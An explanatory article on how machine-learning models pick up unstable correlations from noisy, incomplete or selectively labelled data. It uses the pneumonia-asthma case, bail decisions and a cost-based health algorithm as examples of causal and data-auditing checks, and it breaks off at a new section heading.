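# When machine learning relies on unstable correlations: noisy and incomplete data, and the causal and model-based alternatives

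## Background: predicting an outcome and choosing an action are different problems

Machine learning fits a mathematical rule to recorded examples and uses the rule to predict something about new ones. A hospital might fit one to old patient records to predict which new patients will die, and a bank might fit one to old loans to predict defaults. Most such systems use correlation-based learning, which predicts an outcome from statistical associations in data without accounting for what would change if someone acted. Some of these associations reflect lasting facts about illness or money, but others come from recording errors, missing cases, or the choices that doctors and loan officers made at the time, and those may vanish when the rule is used in a new place or when people begin to act on it. The main alternatives, each with its own assumptions, are causal methods, which estimate what an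 action would do, and model-based methods, which predict an action's consequences with an explicit model of how the situation evolves.

### The pneumonia study

In the 1990s, a group of US researchers wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death from a patient's findings on arrival, including logistic regression (a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors), neural networks and a program that learns if-then rules. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals and tested them on the rest. The aim was for doctors to admit patients at high predicted risk and treat the others as outpatients.

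The models did well by the usual test. About 11% of all the patients died. Seven of the eight models could each pick out the 10% of test patients most likely to survive, roughly 435 people, of whom only about one or two died.

However, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The explanation, which came from conversations with physicians, was that hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes this only as the likely cause. Caruana (2017) added in a lecture that people with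 asthma often seek care sooner.

The pattern was real. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the 14,199 patients two decades later, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and this model ranked patients by risk more accurately than the four others they tried. The prediction was therefore accurate for asthmatic patients who would get the usual hospital treatment, but sending them home because of it would have removed the treatment that made it accurate. The database held only inpatients, so nobody measured how much worse these patients would have done at home. The belief that they would have done much worse is a clinical judgement, though it is hard to doubt.

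The asthma rule violates an assumption the researchers had acknowledged. Cooper and colleagues stated that using their models for admission decisions meant assuming that a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) listed the same assumption among the limitations of their study, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*.

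The team rejected the neural networks, although they were the most accurate models, because no one could inspect them for other patterns of the same kind. In logistic regression, a researcher could find the asthma weight and change it by hand. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think this sort of repair misses the point, because the models estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, while the users wanted to know about survival without it. The objection seems right. The later model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that Caruana and colleagues suspected had the same origin, and changing a weight by hand does not produce an estimate of anyone's risk at home. However, the researchers needed a readable model to discover the problem.

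### What training guarantees

Training starts from n past cases. Each case i has features xᵢ (age, blood pressure, asthma) and an outcome yᵢ (died or survived). A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction f(xᵢ) falls from yᵢ, and the training procedure searches a family of candidate rules for an f that makes the average loss small:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With squared error as the loss and unlimited data, the best possible f(x) is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of deaths among patients whose features are x. This formula contains no information about causes. A finite set of cases also doesn't determine a single rule. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

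A rule can fit its training cases by luck, so developers hold some cases back and measure the error on those. Suppose that each loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the m held-out cases and all future cases are independent draws from one distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on the held-out cases then differs from the true average by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 4,352 held-out patients and δ = 0.05, the measured error rate would be within about two percentage points of the true one, with probability at least 95%.

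The guarantee covers only an average, so a rule can meet it while failing a small group badly. It also no longer holds under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Lasko and colleagues attribute every failure of a probabilistic clinical model at a new site to such a difference, and they count the same hospital at a later date as a new site. A decision rule can cause the shift by itself, by changing the care that patients receive. All the patients in the pneumonia data received hospital care, which patients sent home under the rule would not get.

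### Conditioning and intervening

A forecast uses P(Y | X = x), the distribution of the outcome Y among cases in which X happened to equal x. The effect of an action depends on P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y if someone set X to x in every case and left the rest of the process alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" because ordinary probability notation has no symbol for an action. The causal effect of an action is the difference between the outcome if someone takes it and the outcome if no one does, so it is a comparison of two "do" distributions.

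An example with invented numbers shows how much predicting an outcome can differ from choosing an action. Half the patients in a hospital are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and doctors give intensive care mostly to the severe cases.

| | Share receiving intensive care | Death rate with it | Death rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 5% | 10% |

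Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and gives intensive care to 500 of them. Of those 500, 400 are severe cases and 100 are mild, and 125 die, so P(death | intensive care) is 25%. Of the other 500, 100 are severe and 400 are mild, and 90 die, which is 18%. The death rate is higher with intensive care because more of those patients are severe cases, but the treatment itself lowers the risk of death. If the hospital gave it to everyone, 17.5% would die, and if it gave it to no one, 30% would. These are the "do" quantities. A perfect model that predicted death only from whether a patient received intensive care would correctly give 25% and 18%, but a manager who mistook those rates for the effects of treatment would close the ward.

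In the pneumonia study the data could supply P(death | features, admitted). The decision needed P(death | features, do(send home)).

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It helps identify which associations will still hold after an action. Larger graphs combine three basic patterns.

A common cause, X ← C → Y, is a variable C that influences both X and Y, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. When X is an action, C is a confounder, as severity is in the table above. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a New Zealand cardiovascular risk model fitted to the records of over 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the predicted five-year risk is 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the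 prediction to 8%, but this is not a reason for her to stop taking the pills. Most likely, earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model left out, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk.

In a chain, X → M → Y, X affects Y through M. The association between X and Y is causal, but it disappears if the analyst compares only cases with the same value of M. van Geloven and colleagues use this to explain a puzzling result from the records of more than 17 million UK adults, in which current smokers had a lower risk of death from covid-19 after the model adjusted for other factors. Those factors included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so adjusting for it hid part of the harm. Policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding rules.

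A common effect, X → S ← Y, could make smoking look protective, which masking a harm would not do on its own. Even if X and Y are unrelated in the whole population, they can be associated among cases with the same value of S. Respiratory disease, for example, can come from smoking or from, say, a genetic predisposition, so a non-smoker with the disease is more likely to carry the predisposition than a smoker with it. If the predisposition also raises the risk of dying from covid-19, non-smokers with respiratory disease will look worse off than smokers with it. The same pattern produces selection bias, the distortion that arises when the recorded cases are not a fair sample of the cases of interest. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that attracts both people who exercise little and people who have symptoms. Among its users, those who exercise more would appear more likely to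 be infected.

Training for accuracy uses all of these associations alike, because each lowers the average loss. The asthma rule came from two opposing effects. Asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led to intensive care, which saved lives. The records contain only the net result. Sending the patient home removes the benefit of intensive care but not the added danger from asthma.

### Learning by acting and learning from records

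Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions. Each step begins in a state s, such as a patient's current condition. The decision-maker takes an action a, such as giving a dose of a drug. The state then changes, and the decision-maker receives a reward r, a number that measures how good the result is. A policy π(a | s) is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

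A program that learns a board game tries a move in a given position and observes what follows. It picks its moves by a known rule, often with some randomness, so no hidden factor influences both the move and the result, and the data it collects are about P(outcome | s, do(a)). In medical records, by contrast, a doctor chose each action, perhaps for unrecorded reasons, and the frequencies give P(outcome | s, a). The two probabilities agree only if the recorded state includes every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem because it learns a policy from records of past decisions without trying new actions.

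When the stakes are high, researchers often have only existing records to learn from. Cooper and colleagues considered randomly assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home, which would have answered their question. They ruled it out as unethical because it would have sent home some severely ill patients who would have fared better in hospital.

### What "spurious" means here

Writers on machine learning often call a correlation "spurious" when it misleads a model. In statistics, the word describes a relationship that is not causal. Bell and Wang read 65 works on the subject and found that researchers use it more loosely, for correlations that are irrelevant to the task, that fail to generalise to new data, that a human would not use, or that do social harm.

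A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, yet someone could predict one from the other for years. A correlation can also be stable but harmful, as when a hiring model reproduces a long-standing preference for men.

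From here on, a spurious correlation is one that is unstable across the settings that matter. A shortcut is a feature that carries such a correlation, so it predicts the outcome in the training data but not in the settings where the model is meant to work. This definition requires someone to name the settings. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do, and they note that no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so demanding stability everywhere would make all correlations spurious. For a system that guides decisions, the settings must include the one those decisions create. The link between asthma and survival may have been steady across hospitals as long as all of them sent asthmatics to intensive care, but it was spurious for deciding whom to send home.

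### Writing the decision down

The work therefore begins before anyone fits a model, with a written statement of the decision, the available actions, and whether the question is about a forecast or an effect. If the action does not change the predicted outcome, a forecast is enough, and van Geloven and colleagues give care planning and psychological support as examples. If the action changes the predicted risk, the decision requires a prediction for each action being considered. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to name the treatment decision and the matching risk at the outset.

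Many developers skip this step. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated primary aim of 11 was to help decide whether a new patient should start it. Leaving treatment out of the model doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then predicts risk under whatever care the patients in its data happened to receive. QRISK3, which British doctors use when they consider prescribing statins to prevent heart disease, did not account for people in its data who began taking statins during the follow-up, so it can rate a person as low-risk because similar people later took the drug.

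For pneumonia, the decision is where to treat a patient who has just arrived, and the possible actions are intensive care, an ordinary ward and home. The question is how the risk of death differs between these actions, which is an effect. Stating this would have shown that the database, which included no patients treated at home, lacked data on one of the actions. None of the eight methods could have supplied that data.

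## Examining the data: errors, gaps, selection and stand-in outcomes

Once the decision is written down, the next step is to find out how the data were produced. The outcome column is a good place to start, because errors there damage both training and testing.

### Wrong labels

A label is the recorded outcome for one case, such as "died" or "has diabetes". Label noise means errors in these labels, which come from miscoded diagnoses, careless annotators, or unreported events.

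When an outcome is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the positive labels wrong. Suppose that 2% of people have a disease, and that the records miss 20% of the true cases and wrongly give the diagnosis to 3% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 200 are ill, and 160 of them have the label. Of the 9,800 healthy people, 294 have it too. So only 160 of the 454 positive labels, about 35%, are correct, although nearly 97% of all the labels are. A perfect model that flagged exactly the 200 ill people would appear to find only 35% of the cases when tested against these labels.

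What a model learns from such data depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Errors are random, in the sense that matters here, if their chance depends only on whether the person is ill. Let p(x) be the true risk of a person with features x. With unlimited data, the model learns

P(label = 1 | x) = 0.03 + 0.77 p(x)

because 3% of healthy people and 80% of ill people get the label. Someone with no risk at all scores 3%, and someone with a 50% risk scores 41.5%. The probabilities are wrong, but the ranking of patients is right, and a developer who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for p(x).

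Systematic errors also depend on the features. If patients at two clinics all have a 10% risk, but one clinic misses half its cases and the other misses a tenth, the recorded rates will be 5% and 9%, and the model will learn that patients at the first clinic are safer. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Held-out cases from the same records contain the same errors, so the usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem.

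Missing death records can bias survival estimates. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared a database built from the health records of patients with advanced lung cancer with a national death index. Unrecorded deaths lengthened the estimated median survival by about half a month for patients on first-line platinum chemotherapy. In simulated databases that captured only 72.5% and 63.4% of deaths, the overestimate grew to 2.2 and 3.3 months. Of the patients whose deaths were missing from the database, 74% had their last recorded activity within four months of dying, so it would be a serious mistake to treat them as people who had simply moved to another clinic.

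### Memorised errors

Large neural networks can fit a training set even when its labels are random. Reproducing a wrong label lowers the training loss just as reproducing a right one does, and a large network has enough capacity to memorize individual exceptions. The memorized errors can then worsen predictions for similar new cases. With label noise, models that are more accurate in the training setting can also be less accurate elsewhere, which matters when testing what a model relies on.

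*ChronoSelect* (2025) reviews the common view that networks first learn simple patterns from correctly labelled cases and fit the wrong labels later. Many repair methods rely on this, either by stopping training early or by trusting the cases whose loss stays small and treating the rest as suspect. But rare cases with correct labels are also hard to fit, so the small-loss rule may discard the patients the model has learned least about. The rule may also keep systematic errors, because these are simple patterns that a network may learn early and fit well.

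Networks do not always fit correct labels first, either. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic tasks with some wrong answers mixed in, and the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones in the first rounds of training. This happened in both small and large networks and with three different training algorithms. The tasks are artificial, and the paper's explanation applies to training that uses all the cases at every step, which is uncommon for large networks. Still, before filtering by loss, a developer should use a sample of verified labels to check that the network fits correct labels first.

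*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tries to limit memorisation directly. It adds an extra output to a network and treats that output's success at predicting random labels as a sign of memorisation. The method was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 10% of the labels corrupted. Penalising that success made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels while still fitting the intact ones well, and its accuracy on new images peaked at one penalty strength. However, the labels were corrupted at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help when clinics miss different shares of their cases.

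*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures memorisation by how strongly a model's predictions depend on the recorded labels among cases with the same true class. If the model has memorised none of the noise, its predictions should not depend on the recorded label once the true class is fixed. The measure requires knowing the true class, which is in doubt in ordinary records, so someone has to establish it for a sample of cases.

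The basic check is therefore to draw cases at random and compare their labels with a better source, such as a full chart review or a death register. In the example above, 100 labelled positives would contain about 65 errors, but 100 labelled negatives would contain fewer than one on average. To estimate how many cases were missed, a reviewer has to read many more negatives, or oversample those with high predicted risk and correct the estimate for the oversampling. Comparing error rates across sites and patient groups then helps to show whether the errors are systematic.

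Reviewing the data can change a result a great deal. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automatic extraction of pneumonia patients from hospital records with a carefully verified set. The extraction came close to the verified set, but errors in a minority of cases shifted the mortality rate substantially. Manual review found mistakes in who counted as a pneumonia patient and in how the records described them. Stricter selection criteria helped, although the paper warned that the narrower group might have other biases that would be hard to estimate.

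### Missing values

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes according to why a value is absent. Let M = 1 if the value is missing.

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance that M = 1 depends on nothing about the case. A laboratory that occasionally drops a tube produces gaps like this.
- Data are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded values. For example, doctors might test everyone over 60 and half of everyone else, with every patient's age on file.
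- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the absent value itself, even after accounting for what was recorded. This happens when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill in a way that nobody writes down.

The last class can distort results severely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and doctors test 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. They then test 160 ill and 80 healthy people. If the test is always right, prevalence is 160 out of 240, or 67%, among the tested patients, but only 20% among all 1,000 patients.

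Imputation fills each gap with a value predicted from the rest of the record. Multiple imputation does this several times with random variation, so that the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. Imputation works if the data are missing at random and the imputation model is good. It fails in the example if the record contains nothing that explains why doctors tested some patients, because it then applies the 67% rate from the tested patients to the 760 untested ones, only 40 of whom are ill. A more powerful model would not help, since the record lacks the information it would need.

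An analyst usually cannot tell from the file whether data are missing at random, because the test would require the missing values. Based on the records alone, prevalence could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the untested patients are ill, to 92%, if all of them are. Narrowing this range requires either an assumption or new data. Testing 100 randomly chosen untested patients would find about five who are ill, which would bring the overall estimate close to the true prevalence.

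Discarding incomplete records can make a dataset less representative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with "sufficient data" therefore selects an unusually sick group.

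### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Gaps can also be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 eligible patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year and checked whether the records showed them alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. An order was usually associated with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, it was associated with higher survival.

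The researchers then compared two models for each test. One used the test's result, and the other used its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. Both also used age, sex and race. The timing model did better for 118 of the 174 tests where the result, the timing or both improved the prediction.

White blood cell counts show why. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely test patients at 4 am unless they are worried about them, so the hour reflects a clinical judgement that nobody recorded in the data. Whether patients were hospital inpatients explained only part of the pattern.

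The test results still matter. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models that each considered one test at a time, and part of the advantage of timing came from the interval between repeated tests. With only a single test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 tests and the hour for 104. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so part of the effect of the hour may be biological.

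The paper reasonably objects to treating these patterns as noise, because they can improve a prediction, but it also warns that a model using them might be useful only at the two hospitals studied. If a hospital began to draw everyone's blood at 4 am, the hour of the test would no longer help distinguish between patients, and a model that relied on it would be using a shortcut that had stopped working. A developer can gauge how much a model depends on these patterns by fitting another model to the pattern of measurements alone, without the test results, and comparing the two.

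Recent systems face the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses a neural network to fill gaps across 39 laboratory measurements before a second model makes its predictions. The paper acknowledges that information about which tests doctors ordered can pass through the imputation, and it includes control analyses to measure how much this information contributes. It also notes that patients who survive longer supply more data, a bias partly offset by capping the number of sequences from each patient. Even with stronger imputation, studies still need to report how much their predictions depend on doctors' testing habits.

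### Outcomes recorded only for some people

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if it releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) formalised this for machine learning. Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Selective labels are a kind of missing data in which the label itself is missing.

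Selection can bias a model when the decision-maker relied on information missing from the data. For example, a judge might see two defendants with the same long criminal record, release one because an employer vouches for him, and jail the other. Only the released man's behaviour enters the data, so a model may underestimate the risk associated with a long record. Recording "no offence" for everyone in jail would be worse, because the model would learn that the people judges jail are especially safe.

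Money also affects whose outcomes are in the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. The defendants with known outcomes may therefore be richer than the rest, as well as less dangerous in a judge's view.

When a model makes the decisions, it also selects its later training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which the model accepts only one type of applicant, and every applicant of that type turns out well. Retraining on the accepted cases then pushes the model's parameter to the most extreme value allowed, because the recorded cases include no bad outcomes.

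Selective labels distort the testing of a model as well as its training. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram. Whether a patient gets diagnostic tests depends partly on the electrocardiogram and partly on clinical information that the model never receives. The model's accuracy among tested patients can therefore differ considerably from its accuracy among all patients who arrive. Selective labels can also distort comparisons between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a policy can learn to accept similarly qualified people from two groups, which makes it look fair, while the groups as a whole remain unequally qualified.

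### How the bail study handled the problem

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether an algorithm could decide better than judges which defendants to jail before trial. They had crime outcomes only for released defendants. To get around this, they relied mainly on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

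In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers use the algorithm to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, and count those ten as jailed. Both groups now have 80 released defendants whose outcomes are known, so no one has to guess what a jailed person would have done. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about which additional defendants to jail.

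One of the study's policy simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures deserve less confidence than the comparison between judges, because jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges jailed, and their behaviour after release has to be assumed. The comparison works only where cases reach decision-makers nearly at random and some decision-makers are more lenient than others. It can't evaluate releasing people whom every judge would jail.

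Without such an accident of assignment, the remedies are weaker. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the records can give an exact answer if the labels are missing at random given the recorded features, and if people with every combination of features have some chance of being selected. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. If doctors tested every patient with a fever and nobody else, the recorded fever would fully explain who was tested, but there would be no results for patients without one. When judges act on information outside the file, the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error.

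Experts can sometimes supply part of the missing data. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, no one finds out whether the patient would have recovered. For uncertain cases of this kind, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to estimate the outcome, and it evaluates the model on these cases separately from those with a known outcome. The separation is sensible because the clinicians may share the beliefs that led to the treatment decision, which makes agreement with their estimates weaker evidence than agreement with what happened.

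A bank can take a more direct approach by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, accepting some defaults to get data on who repays. Courts and hospitals can rarely do anything similar.

### Outcomes that stand in for others

A label can be free of error and still record the wrong thing. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. They use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. One widely used algorithm predicted health costs, on the theory that the patients with high costs are the ones who need help.

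*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses this algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Their scores were equal because unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

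By some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good proxy for health. The check that matters compares the average outcome Y for the two groups at the same score R:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

A score that passes this check when Y is cost can still fail it when Y is illness. Comparing average costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients' care cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, but they also had more active chronic illnesses, at 1.90 against 1.20.

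The remedy is to predict an outcome closer to the programme's purpose, but the alternatives also have flaws. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, and people with poor access to doctors get fewer diagnoses, so the gap of one condition may understate the real difference. Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory values and vital signs, which are more objective but exist only for people who were measured. Need was itself a second stand-in. The programme was meant to help those who would benefit most, and the health systems assumed that these were the people with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that who benefits is a causal question, which even a perfect measure of illness would not answer.

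A stand-in that works in one setting may also fail in another. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, trained models on cells treated with a gene-targeting tool. They couldn't directly measure how well the tool had worked, so they used a score based on changes in gene activity. A simple linear model explained about 36% of the variation in this score for held-out data from the same cells on the same day. On measurements from five days later, it did worse than always guessing the average. Models trained on a different cell type did much better than that.

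The paper attributes the collapse to a changed relation between the measurements and the score, but part of it may come from how the score is calculated. The score is activity on day 7 minus activity on day 2, so a high day 2 measurement tends to lower it and a high day 7 measurement tends to raise it. A model trained on day 2 and tested on day 7 could fail for that reason alone. The paper reports the same pattern with recomputed labels, which reduces the worry without obviously removing it. It proposes comparing which features are associated with the label in each setting and distrusting the model where the associations change. This check takes little effort and is useful whichever explanation is right.

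### Too few cases

Accurate and complete records may still contain too few of the cases that matter. If none of 30 patients in a subgroup died, the true death rate could still be 9.5%, since at that rate all 30 would survive about 5% of the time.

When a dataset contains few outcomes, some features can also match them by chance. Suppose that ten patients died and the file has 1,000 yes-or-no features, each set by an independent coin toss. For about two of those features, all ten patients who died will have the same value, and a flexible model may use those features to predict death. Testing the model on held-out cases can reveal the coincidence, but only if those cases include enough deaths.

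An auditor should therefore count outcomes within each group and for each available action, because a large file can lack one action entirely, as the pneumonia database did. When there are few cases, a developer can use fewer features or pull a small group's estimate towards that of similar groups. The second option assumes that the groups are similar, which is a medical or social judgement. If nobody can defend that judgement, the system should not make predictions for that group until there are more data.

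### Information from the future

Leakage is the use of information in training that will not be available when the model makes its prediction. A model meant to predict pneumonia when a patient arrives might use a prescription that the doctor wrote after diagnosing it. The model will be very accurate on old records but useless in practice, because the prescription field is still blank when the patient arrives.

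Dates in the records often make the problem hard to see. Agniel and colleagues note that a diabetes code is dated to the diagnosis, although the disease began earlier. Similarly, a laboratory result may carry the time the test was ordered, although the doctor received the result hours later. Researchers face similar timing problems when they try to learn a treatment policy from sepsis records.

Whether a column leaks information depends on the decision the model supports. A model predicting survival can legitimately use, at 5 am, the fact that a doctor ordered a blood test at 4 am. A system that advises whether to order the test cannot, because that fact reveals the decision it is meant to advise on.

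Information can also leak between rows. Researchers in Andrew Ng's group split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random into training and test images. Images of the same person could then appear in both sets, and a model could gain accuracy by recognising the patient's anatomy. Filling gaps or rescaling values with statistics from the whole file, including the test cases, leaks information more subtly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found in 2023 that leakage had affected at least 294 publications in 17 disciplines.

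Suspiciously high accuracy is the usual sign of data leakage. The developer should record when each input becomes available, remove any that arrive after the decision, and keep all of one person's records in either the training set or the test set. If the system will predict the future, the test cases should also come from a later period than the training cases. If removing a single column sharply lowers accuracy, the developer has good reason to ask the staff who enter the data what that column means.

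An auditor can work through the defects in this order:

| Defect | Symptom | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Rare outcome with many false positives; probabilities too close together | Compare a random sample with a better source | Relabel; correct for known error rates; limit memorisation |
| Systematic label errors | Recorded rates differ between sites or groups without a medical reason | Compare error rates by site and group | Change the recording rule; link to another register |
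| Missing values | Tested patients differ from untested ones; a model without results still predicts well | Ask why values are absent; test some of the untested | Impute if missing at random; otherwise collect data or report a range |
| Selective labels | No outcomes for rejected, jailed or untreated people | List who could never have received a label | Use near-random assignment or random acceptance; otherwise report a range |
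| Stand-in outcome | Equal scores but unequal need | Compare groups at the same score on a second outcome | Predict an outcome closer to the purpose |
| Sparse data | Wide error margins; patterns that vanish in new samples | Count outcomes by group and by action | Collect more cases; simplify; pool similar groups; decline to predict |
| Leakage | Implausibly high accuracy | Trace when each input becomes available; split by person and date | Remove late inputs; repeat the test |

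## Testing whether a model relies on shortcuts

Records can pass all of these checks and still contain a shortcut. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small marker in the corner of the image. The diagnoses are correct and no images are missing, but the marker predicts illness, so a model trained on these images will probably use it.

### Why correct training selects a shortcut

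In a simplified version of this example, half the patients are ill and each image has two yes-or-no features. One is a real sign of disease, such as a shadow on the lung, which agrees with the diagnosis for 85% of patients. The other is the marker, which agrees with it for 95%. The two features make their errors independently. For 10,000 patients, the expected counts are:

| | Patients | Marker is right | Real sign is right |
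|---|---|---|---|
| The two features agree | 8,150 | 8,075 | 8,075 |
| The two features disagree | 1,850 | 1,425 | 425 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,500 |

When the features disagree, the marker is right 77% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows the marker. It scores 95%, and no other rule based on these two features can beat it. With "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, the log odds of illness given the marker S and the real sign R are

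ln [P(ill | S, R) / P(healthy | S, R)] = 2.94 S + 1.73 R

The weights are ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. The real sign has the smaller weight, so it changes how confident the model is but not its answer.

If a second hospital's images carry the marker at random, the rule's accuracy there falls to 50%, while the real sign would still give 85%. When the marker and the real sign disagree, the model still assigns a 77% probability to its answer, but that answer is right only 15% of the time, when the real sign is wrong.

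More data from the first hospital would only confirm that the marker is the better predictor. Data from the second hospital would help, but only if there were enough of it. If a share q of the training cases comes from the second hospital, the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95 − 45q percent of all training cases, which stays above 85% until q passes 22%.

Neural networks can also learn a shortcut instead of the intended feature when both are equally accurate. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would have solved the task. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.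 A convolutional network, which is designed to detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, could not have learned this shortcut, so the choice of architecture affects which shortcuts are available.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why even simple linear models rely on shortcuts in easy tasks. The first reason is geometric: a model that uses the shortcut for most cases needs the real feature only for the few exceptions, so it can often fit the data with smaller weights overall, which training tends to favour. The second is statistical: early training steps increase the shortcut's weight because the shortcut is right for most cases, and later steps can take a very long time to undo this.

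### Equal scores, different models

A learning task is underspecified when several rules do equally well on held-out cases but would behave differently on other kinds of cases. The star and moon rules are an example, since they do equally well on new pictures with the same layout.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how much models with similar test scores can differ. The researchers trained the same language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that test whether a model recognises, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

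A test result therefore applies to one trained model, and developers need to test a retrained version again even if its code and data are unchanged. They can also train several versions and compare them on cases where a suspected shortcut fails. If the versions disagree widely, more than one rule fits the training data.

### New sites and later periods

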